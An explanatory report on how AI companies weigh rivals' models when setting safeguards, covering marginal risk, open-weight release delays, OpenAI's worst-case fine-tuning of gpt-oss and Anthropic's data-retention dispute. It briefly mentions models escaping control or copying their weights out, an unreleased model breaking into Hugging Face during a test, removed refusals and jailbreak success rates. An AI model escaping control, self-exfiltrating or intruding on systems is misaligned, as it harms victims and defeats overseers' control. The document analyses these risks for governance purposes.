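OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* has no clause about matching rivals, but OpenAI (2026) says that the older document remains the foundation of its approach. In August, the company announced that it is changing the older document too (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). When OpenAI concluded that its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, it announced stronger safeguards for the release in *Path to Astra*.

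Google DeepMind considers rivals' models when it assesses safeguards against misuse, but does not list them among the factors for judging safeguards against a misaligned model. It may accept security (protection of the weights against theft and tampering) that matches what others apply to similar models. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that the policy still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

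Google DeepMind sets its misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI, and OpenAI's legal framework uses a 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons. But both companies let rivals' current models influence how much protection they require. A model can therefore count as dangerous by a fixed standard and still be released with weaker safeguards because a rival's are worse.

### Three judgements about a rival

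Williams and colleagues break the decision to relax safeguards into three steps. A company has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as it fears, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would leave total risk about the same.

Judging a model's capabilities is hard even with full access to it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. A company has much less information about a rival's model. Public results may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. Companies also set their thresholds differently, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that outsiders often cannot compare or audit those thresholds.

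A cautious company should require stronger evidence to conclude that a rival's model is dangerous than to conclude that its own is. OpenAI sometimes treats its own model as having crossed a threshold because it cannot rule this out, which leads to more protection. If it applied the same rule to a rival's model, it would too easily conclude that the model was dangerous and weaken its own safeguards in response. OpenAI's promise of rigorous confirmation is consistent with a higher standard for rivals' models, but the company doesn't define what would count as confirmation.

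The rival's safeguards are even harder to assess. Companies keep some of them secret, and a model's answers may not reveal what its developer did before release. Two companies may also use different techniques that work equally well. OpenAI's routine review relies on public evidence of safeguards, so it can underrate a rival that keeps its safeguards secret. The Future of Life Institute had the same difficulty when it graded companies from the outside. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards.

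These problems are smaller when the rival publishes its weights, since anyone can then test the model directly. Companies can also give each other access, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for a joint testing exercise in 2025.

The last judgement, about total risk, requires a company to decide what counts as a "meaningful" increase, or a "small" one in Anthropic's former wording. Neither company gave a numerical threshold. Competitive pressure and ordinary bias may also lead a company to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rival's. Even without bias, a company with an independent 80% chance of getting each of the three judgements right would get all three right only about half the time.

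A correct judgement can also go out of date. A rival that serves its model from its own computers might fix a weak safeguard within days. A company that had relaxed its own safeguards because of that weakness would then have the weaker safeguards, and another company could relax its safeguards in response.

### When would misuse stay the same?

Williams and colleagues give three conditions under which a company could lower its safeguards against deliberate misuse to a rival's level without increasing the total risk, assuming the two models are equally capable. Misusers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together.

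In the earlier example of 1,000 would-be attackers, suppose that 1% of those who use the rival's model succeed each year, compared with 0.1% of those who use the careful developer's. If all 1,000 already use the rival's model, the expected number of successes is 10 a year, whatever the careful developer does. But if only 600 know about the rival's model and can use it, and the other 400 use the careful developer's, the expected total is 6.4, with 6 from the first group and 0.4 from the second. If the careful developer then relaxes its safeguards to the rival's level, the total rises to 10.

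Williams and colleagues question both conditions about access. People may not know which model is the most dangerous and may use the best-known one instead. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but moving from an ordinary online service to an open-weight model can require computing equipment and technical skill. Companies have some idea of how legitimate customers switch, but they know far less about the 400 people in this example, on whom the result depends.

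The condition about combining models is the least likely to hold, because one model may be better at planning an attack and another at writing the code for it. If all 1,000 people already use the rival's model, and a second poorly guarded model raises their success rate from 1% to 1.5%, the number who succeed rises from 10 to 15. That is a 50% increase in risk, even though the second model is no more dangerous than the first.

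### Accidents and loss of control

The case for matching a rival's level of risk is even weaker for accidents. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice is exposed to that chatbot's mistakes, and another company's mistakes don't reduce that risk. Williams and colleagues give the examples of bad health advice, help with suicide attempts and "AI psychosis", a term for harmful effects on users' mental health.

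Suppose two companies have a million users each. One causes 4 serious accidents a year and the other 20. If the safer company relaxes its precautions until it is as bad as its rival, the total rises from 24 to 40. The company could still truthfully tell its customers that its product was no more dangerous than what was already on sale, even though 16 more people a year would be harmed.

The risk of loss of control can depend more on the number of developers than on the number of customers. If each inadequately controlled model independently has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99% with two models and 5.9% with six. Shared flaws could make several models fail in the same circumstances. The probability would then rise by less, but the event might be worse. Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped systems could amplify each other's harmful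 behaviour or exchange code and strategies.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to examine how risk changes as the number of developers grows. Total risk rises in the cases the paper calibrates, even though each developer may devote a smaller share of its computing power to capability research. This result depends on the paper's assumptions, including a fixed hazard for each advance.

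Google DeepMind's decision to ignore rivals when it assesses safeguards against misalignment therefore makes sense. Its rule on security is harder to defend. The company notes that protecting the weights also guards against a model copying itself to outside computers. If a thief can easily steal an equally good model elsewhere, stronger security at Google DeepMind may prevent little theft, but it would still help stop the company's own model from copying itself out, however weak a rival's security is.

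### Ten small steps

The comparison can go wrong over time even if every individual judgement is correct. Suppose that companies accept any release that adds no more than 5% to the risk from the models already available. If the starting risk is 100 expected deaths a year, the first release raises it to 105. That figure becomes the baseline for the next release, which can raise it to 110.25. After ten such steps, the risk is

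100 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 163

Ten steps of 5% raise the number of deaths a year by about 63%, although no company has broken the rule. Each step adds more than the last because it is 5% of a larger number. The first adds 5 deaths a year and the tenth adds nearly 8. If six companies released models in turn, ten steps would take fewer than two rounds.

Measuring risk against a fixed baseline would reveal the rise. If the rule instead capped total risk at 20% above the starting level, the first three releases would pass, but the fourth would fail because it would bring the total to about 22% above that level.

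The main danger Alaga and Chen see in post-AI baselines is that every new model can look safe when judged only by the risk it adds, while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. Critics call this the boiling frog problem, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up. AIGI, an Oxford University group that studies AI governance, points out that discussions of AI risk management often focus on the processes of individual companies, but society accepts the risk from all of them together (AIGI, 2025).

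The industry is somewhat aware of the problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) defends considering marginal risk because safety frameworks are most valuable when a model is more effective than existing tools. But Williams and colleagues report that the forum, an association of AI companies, has also warned of "risk creep".

The 63% is an illustration, and real risk may not compound so steadily. Defenses also improve as software companies fix flaws and hospitals prepare for outbreaks, so a model released later may do less damage than the same model would have done earlier. A moving baseline causes trouble when the rule permits a small increase every time and never requires a decrease. If every release instead had to cut the risk by 5%, ten releases would reduce it by 40%.

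Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A developer that has tested its model can meet the first recommendation with one more comparison, by reporting the model's effect against both baselines. Reducing total risk is much harder, because once it is unacceptable, each company may be responsible for at most a few per cent of it.

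Standards can also fall suddenly. Williams and colleagues worry that if companies measure themselves against their competitors, a single careless developer could prompt the others to lower their standards to keep up. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) likewise warns that these comparisons could let companies weaken their standards collectively. OpenAI's fourth condition offers some protection because it requires the company to keep its standards above the careless developer's, but it sets no minimum margin.

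### Is a safeguard that prevents nothing a waste?

Companies that compare themselves with rivals have a reasonable argument, because a safeguard that prevents no harm still uses money and staff time that could do more good elsewhere, and it may turn away legitimate users. The expense can be large. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring, which checks its most capable models as they run, adds about 20% to the computing those models need.

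A weak safeguard can even increase harm. Suppose the earlier developer, with a million ordinary users and 10 expected accidents a year, adds a clumsy filter that cuts the accident rate from 10 to 9.5 per million. The filter also drives away 200,000 users, 160,000 of whom switch to a rival with a rate of 20 per million. The users who stay cause 7.6 expected accidents a year and those who switch cause 3.2, for a total of 10.8. Removing the filter would make people safer if those users came back.

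In that case, the developer has a good reason to remove the filter because it has compared total harm with and without it. A rival's lack of a filter would not have been enough reason on its own. For example, Constantin reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test, and that the company's monitoring wasn't running on that model. OpenAI would have had just as much reason to monitor it even if no rival monitored its own models.

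A company can sometimes be held liable even when its precautions alone would have changed nothing. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can say that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at its mine. Courts in some places would still hold all five liable, because asking whether the harm would have happened anyway, which is the usual test, would excuse them all.

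Suppose three AI developers each have an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 87.5%, and it falls only to 75% if one developer stops, so each can call itself responsible for just 12.5 percentage points. The three shares add up to 37.5 points, less than half of the total. Judging a developer by its marginal risk is most lenient when the others are already very dangerous, which is also when the world most needs all of them to stop.

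Williams and colleagues think that a company that adopts a safeguard and later weakens it to match a rival may be especially exposed to lawsuits, because it can hardly claim it couldn't have foreseen the risk. They do not offer a full legal analysis. If weakening a safeguard is riskier in court than never having had one, a cautious lawyer might advise against adopting it. Liability also works best when victims can identify the companies involved, as when several image generators produce fake intimate pictures of the same person. It would be a weak deterrent against a catastrophe whose damage exceeded the companies' total assets.

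Other industries use marginal risk, but seldom in this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. The closest parallel they found is in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus may seem to add little risk if several others already work with it. However, those laboratories operate under strict official oversight.

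European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Like OpenAI's clause, it compares a system with what others already offer, but it holds the new system to the standard of the safest one. Suppose that four AI developers block 99%, 98%, 95% and 60% of attempted attacks. A company that applied GAMAB would have to block at least 99%. Under OpenAI's clause, the developer at 99% could in principle drop to 61% if it judged that the increase in total risk was not meaningful and met the other conditions.

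The transport rule limits how dangerous each system is, not how many there are, so a tenth AI model as safe as the best of the other nine could still add to the total risk. A developer that adopted the rule voluntarily would also be at a disadvantage, because it would have to match its safest rival while competing with the least careful one.

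## Does withholding open weights help when others publish theirs?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor use, enforce safeguards or recall the model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the result as a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse when the model has dangerous abilities.

Keeping a model's weights private does little to protect the public once another company publishes an equally capable model, because attackers can download that one instead. Withholding therefore mostly delays attackers' access, and the value of the delay depends on how long it lasts and what defenders do in the meantime.

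### How long does the protection last?

Researchers estimate the wait by finding which closed model a new open-weight model matches on tests, then counting the months between their releases. Several estimates appeared in 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability, and its researcher Barry did the same for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring and published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested both models only on cybersecurity.

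| Who estimated it | Open-weight models | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best since January 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

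Much of the spread probably comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the best American models, while CAISI, which included unpublished tests, put it eight months behind. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on private ones and four to six on public ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer estimates may be more accurate.

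It is also hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI's figure for cybersecurity was six to ten months for most of 2025 and has since fallen, but Epoch AI's estimate for general ability has risen slightly from three months. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, December 2026) reported that a new Chinese open-weight model had matched a closed American one within 93 days. The model was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on another index, so the 93 days don't measure its distance from the frontier.

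A frontier developer that keeps its weights private therefore delays public access to open weights of that capability by roughly four to eight months. The delay is shorter for developers behind the frontier. If open models lag the frontier by six months and a company's model is four months behind the leader, a comparable open-weight model is due in two months. If one already exists, withholding the weights makes almost no difference.

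Leading developers' choices also affect how far behind their rivals are. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and replicate the models' abilities. Developers of open models can therefore use a closed model to catch up. Publishing its weights would presumably help them more, since they could build on the model itself.

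### What can defenders do with the time?

Suppose attackers with a new model could exploit a fixed stock of software flaws, and defenders with the same model fix half of the remaining flaws every *H* months. If attackers get such a model *L* months after the defenders, the share of flaws already gone is

1 − 2^(−*L*/*H*)

If defenders halve the number of unrepaired flaws every six months, they repair 37% of them during a four-month lag and 60% during an eight-month lag, before attackers get the open-weight model. If harm is proportional to the number of flaws left, it should fall by about the same share. This part of the gain lasts after the model appears, because the repaired flaws stay repaired. For equipment that owners update slowly, with half the flaws gone after two years, the two figures drop to 11% and 21%.

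The calculation assumes that no attacker has the ability during the head start, but some state hackers may have it anyway, and other attackers may get past a closed model's safeguards. It also assumes that defenders can use the withheld model. A developer that shut them out would waste much of the head start. Biology has fewer quick fixes than software, and a few months is a short time to develop and stock a vaccine, so a lag of this length may do little more than postpone a biological danger.

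Anthropic deliberately used such a head start in 2026. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyber exploits by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after the announcement, attackers could download Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which had similar abilities.

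Flaws still have to be fixed after they are found. Fasano and colleagues also work for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its restrictions were justified. Keeping the weights private explains only part of the benefit, because Anthropic also did not sell Mythos Preview to the public, so attackers couldn't open an account and try to get past its safeguards. A company that withholds weights but sells access to everyone should expect a smaller benefit.

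GLM-5.3 was also behind the best models of its time. In Z.AI's results on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54% and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 78%, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Defenders using Mythos 5 could presumably still find flaws that GLM-5.3 would miss.

Attackers use open-weight models. In late September and early October 2026, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The case shows that the danger is real, but it is hard to know how much the model added to it, because the attacker might have got as far with other software.

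### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI faced a different situation in August 2025, when it was preparing to publish gpt-oss-120b and other companies had already published strong open-weight models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked how dangerous a determined attacker could make gpt-oss, and whether it would then be more dangerous than existing models.

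Developers had tended to report how often the released version of a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, instead considered an attacker who had technical skill and perhaps millions of dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They made private versions of the model that no longer refused requests and were as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had judged to be below its High capability threshold.

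In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal tests and did worse on the rest. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though some of its leads were within the margin of error. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

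The cybersecurity results were less worrying. The altered model scored below o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles, and no other method Wallace and colleagues tried raised its performance by more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the puzzles. An attacker searching code in private might manage that many attempts, but one attacking a live system would probably be noticed. In simulated attacks on whole networks, every model scored zero without hints, so these tests showed that the models were weak but could not rank them.

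OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company used these results to assess whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss to High capability in either field. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the tested versions had not reached that level. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well.

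General benchmarks also show no sign that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was far ahead of what people could already download. It scores about 141 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 142 for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1 and 146 for a Qwen model released that July, and the margins of error overlap.

OpenAI thus used marginal risk as an additional test alongside a limit on absolute capability. Wallace and colleagues gave the comparison with existing models more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do so little after publishing the weights. That reasoning is debatable, since being unable to undo a release seems at least as good a reason to demand a lower absolute risk. The model passed both tests, so OpenAI did not have to decide whether to release a model that was above the capability limit but no more dangerous than its rivals.

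The study could have erred in either direction. Wallace and colleagues did not alter the rival models in the same way, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead and therefore its marginal risk. But their training data were limited and their software tools fairly simple, so a real attacker might get more out of the model than they did. They also warned of the gradual rise in risk described earlier, in which a series of releases that each make a small difference could bring open-weight models to High capability.

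Open-weight models have since improved quickly. By the summer of 2026, GLM-5.2 was getting about 11 steps into a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. UK AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The simulation differs from OpenAI's and has no active defenders, but a developer repeating OpenAI's study today would be less likely to get only scores of zero.

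### How many businesses use open models?

If American developers keep their weights private, some customers may turn to Chinese models, and the available figures seem inconsistent about how many already have. Ramp, which tracks what businesses spend through its services, finds little use of open-weight models. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, published in September 2026, reports that 6.4% of businesses that buy AI use platforms offering open-weight models. That is 3.6% of all the businesses in Ramp's data, compared with 43.8% that pay Anthropic and 39.8% that pay OpenAI.

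An earlier letter, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, adds that businesses buying AI for the first time still choose the American model companies. The growth in spending on open models comes from experienced customers with large AI bills.

The House Homeland Security Committee reached a very different conclusion in November. Its report with the select committee finds that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, though much of this use is hard to track. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that versions of Alibaba's Qwen help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise some 250,000 support cases and calls. It also reports that DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations.

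Both accounts can be right, because Ramp counts payments and the committees looked at use. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid no Chinese developer. A company that downloads Qwen and runs it on rented servers pays for the servers, and the bill may not identify the model. A business can also use a Chinese model without knowing it, by subscribing to another company's product that contains one.

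Ramp thinks its 6.4% figure is too high because the platforms it counts also sell access to closed models. But the figure also leaves out companies that run downloaded models themselves, so the true share could be higher or lower. The share of businesses is also a poor measure of volume, since one company like Airbnb can process more text than thousands of small firms.

The committees investigated three companies that were using Chinese models, which shows that some large firms rely on them but not how common this is. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that developers have published over 100,000 models derived from Qwen on the hosting site Hugging Face, but that count includes models whether or not anyone uses them.

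Neither source shows that safety restrictions drove these customers away. The House committees attribute adoption to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the frontier. In UK AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Customers who would otherwise buy a small American model are less certain to save money. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost from 53% less to 41% more than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the task.

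Withholding weights may still have sent some business to China. Firms that wanted a cheap model they could adapt and run themselves might have chosen an American one if any had been good enough. This displacement is unusual because many of these customers may never have used the closed model.

### Are the Chinese models less safe?

The effect on total risk depends partly on how the models these customers choose compare with American ones. In government tests, the Chinese models have mostly had weaker safeguards, though the gap has varied by task.

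CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, even when they included a publicly known trick for getting past refusals. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten practical exploit-building tasks with no openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. Hidden instructions in an email or document were less likely to turn it against its user than they were with other open-weight models, but more likely than with the American models.

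Other models did worse. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that when CAISI asked a DeepSeek model to help with hacking and internet fraud, the model never refused, while similar American models refused almost every request. CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with exploit development and offensive operations without objecting. But on 41 ExploitBench tasks it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target. The best closed models did so on about 20 tasks on average with their safeguards off, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

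Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models. These figures come from a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer.

These comparisons mix the effect of a developer's nationality with the effect of openness. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against closed American models running with their external filters. If those models' weights were public, attackers could switch off both the filters and the refusals. For deliberate misuse, much of the American advantage therefore comes from keeping the weights private.

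The advantage could persist among ordinary users, who have no reason to alter the safeguards. If an American open-weight model is harder to hijack, a delivery company that uses it unmodified is less likely to have its assistant leak customers' data. Safer defaults can therefore prevent accidents and attacks on users, though they do little to stop a user who wants to cause harm.

### The arguments for publishing

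Open weights let researchers, including some of UK AISI's own staff, study a model's inner workings. They also let a hospital keep patients' data on its own computers and rely on a model that no supplier can change or withdraw. Keeping data in-house would meet much of the demand for zero data retention without a special contract. People who favour withholding can reply that older or smaller models are enough for many of these purposes. Google DeepMind, for instance, publishes its Gemma models while keeping its stronger Gemini models closed. But researchers studying a problem that appears only in the newest models would still need access to those models.

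Supporters of openness also worry that if only a few companies hold the best weights, those companies will decide who may use the technology, on what terms and at what price. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as in 2023, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. They regard this as indirect evidence of the benefits of openness, since few studies have measured the economic effect of advanced open-weight models.

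Opponents reply that published weights give attackers the same independence. Published weights also spread power less evenly than the word "open" suggests. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, far too many to run on an ordinary laptop. Users can keep a model they have downloaded, but they depend on its developer for the next one. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

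The committees want American companies to offer an alternative to the Chinese models. In the earlier formula, this means lowering the harm rate of whichever model people who want open weights end up using. Few will switch to an American model that is clearly worse than GLM-5.3, but one that is clearly better gives attackers a tool they didn't have before. The argument works best for a model that is about as capable as the best existing open-weight one, ships with better safeguards and is competitively priced. OpenAI could make roughly that case for gpt-oss.

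### The arguments for withholding

A developer cannot take back weights it has published. This is a good reason to wait when the evidence is unclear, because a developer that withholds its weights by mistake can still publish them next month.

Waiting can be hard to reverse too, because customers build on what is available. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take six months. An American company that publishes its weights a year late may have lost the customers it hoped to attract to other models. Those customers could still switch, so this loss is less permanent than a release, but it is still a disadvantage of waiting.

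A more basic objection is that someone else will publish anyway. This objection was stronger for OpenAI in August 2025, when several companies had already published comparable models, than for Z.AI in August 2026. In Z.AI's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench, while Kimi K3, the other leading open-weight model, scored 32%. If Z.AI had kept the weights private, attackers who wanted an open-weight model would have had a much weaker one until another developer caught up. The objection is weakest for the developer about to publish the most dangerous open-weight model, because that is when waiting would give the most protection.

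Withholding weights delays attackers only until another developer publishes comparable ones. For example, three companies might be able to release such weights four, six and nine months after the first closed model. If only the earliest holds back, attackers wait two more months. If the earliest two hold back, attackers wait five more months. Holding back makes no difference for the last company unless the other two do the same.

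A short lag can also lead people to underrate the danger of the open-weight models themselves. In June, CNAS (2026) argued for judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. A model six months behind a very dangerous frontier may still be dangerous, and the length of the lag doesn't show whether the models can write a convincing scam email or break into a bank.

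### Between open and closed

Developers can stage a release instead of publishing everything immediately or publishing nothing. They first give access to a few users or sell monitored access, watch what happens, and publish the weights later if the results are reassuring. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI did a brief version of this with GLM-5.3, selling access from the launch but planning to hold back the weights for about two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model.

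Two weeks is enough time to run tests, but not to repair much software. If half the flaws are fixed every six months, as in the earlier calculation, about 6% would be fixed in two weeks, compared with about 44% during five months of restricted access like Mythos Preview's. Two weeks without incident is also weak evidence of safety.

A developer could instead release a model's weights only after an equally capable open-weight model exists. Each release would then add little to what attackers can do, while researchers and small companies would still get useful models. But the timing of each release would depend on the developer's least cautious rival. The developer would also need to compare dangerous abilities separately, because a model can be average overall but unusually good at finding security flaws.

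Özcan and colleagues want the amount of access to depend on evidence that a model is safe. The most dangerous models would stay closed, and developers could open access to others in tiers as they showed that the risks were manageable. But developers have no common standard for deciding which tier a model belongs in, so one company may publish, after minimal testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to publish. Outside checks are also incomplete. MacCarthy (2026) points out in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the US government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models.

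Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. An attacker who removes the model's refusals can't uncover knowledge it never acquired. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in joint research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering was over ten times more effective at resisting later tampering than defences added after training, with little loss of general ability. Its researchers rate data curation and full-access audits, in which outside testers can modify the model as an attacker would, among the most important techniques for open-weight models.

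OpenAI's experience was less encouraging. It filtered hazardous biology material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several other biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues found that the model still scored about as well on biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general capability but had not had its biology data cut in the same way. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because halving some of the data is much milder than removing a dangerous subject. Wallace and colleagues also suggest that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology.

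Filtering is probably harder to apply to cybersecurity, where the dangerous skill is close to an ordinary one. A developer can leave papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data and still have a useful office assistant, but a coding model has to be trained on code. When Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 to write software and find security flaws, the model's score for exploiting flaws more than doubled, a larger gain than the company had intended.

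## What happened when Anthropic refused unmonitored use of its strongest models?

A developer that keeps its weights private must still decide whether to sell access it cannot monitor. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped selling such access to its two strongest models. OpenAI publicly took the opposite course ten weeks later, and within two weeks of that Anthropic had softened its rule. The two companies compete for many of the same customers, so the episode offers some evidence of how much business a monitoring requirement shifts to rivals.

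### A rule without exceptions

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved partners. It would keep prompts and answers from both models for at least 30 days, even for customers whose contracts specified zero data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that these customers could keep zero data retention on older Claude models, but not in any workspace or company account with access to the new ones.

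Keeping a 30-day log is ordinary. OpenAI also does so by default, and exempts only customers it has approved for zero data retention or a similar arrangement. Anthropic's rule was unusual because it removed that kind of exemption.

Anthropic refused because attacks can be spread over many requests, a danger OpenAI also recognises. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either conversation alone could come from a system administrator. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, Anthropic's September threat report has since described a real operation against roughly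 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, and that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps private, declined to run its verified tests of the model to avoid exposing the questions. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, quotes an adviser who saw an "almost allergic reaction" among companies. The adviser's firm works closely with Anthropic, so he had little obvious reason to exaggerate. By September, Nvidia, Palantir and others had restricted their use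 of advanced models, according to a report by The Information summarised in Tom's Hardware (*Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*).

Much of this alarm was about trade secrets. In July, the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir, which sell their own AI products, warned companies that the leading AI developers could absorb their know-how. Anthropic and OpenAI say they do not train on business customers' data without permission, and the June rule did not change that. Even a bank that believed Anthropic could object to the rule, because hackers can steal stored conversations and courts can demand them. In 2025, the judge in a copyright suit by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with ZDR, because it had never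 stored their data.

The US government interrupted the experiment on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including its own non-citizen staff (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check who its users were, so it took Fable 5 offline for everyone. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that global access had returned by the next day.

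### OpenAI's alternative and Anthropic's change of course

On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer zero data retention (ZDR) for its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns of misuse across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI noted that some recent releases had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content, and that this conflicted with many organisations' security obligations. It did not name Anthropic, but people in the industry would have known which company it meant.

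Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic would soften its rule. Anthropic confirmed this on 1 September, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that lets customers hold the 30 days of records themselves. The system was not ready, so in the meantime Anthropic offered eligible customers ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1.

Both systems are now available as products. By early November, OpenAI had added ZDR with Private Safety Processing to its published terms, which require customers to set up storage they control. Anthropic's system followed later that month. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Pogorelec describes the release as a public beta, available directly from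 Anthropic and through Amazon and Google, with support for Microsoft's cloud planned.

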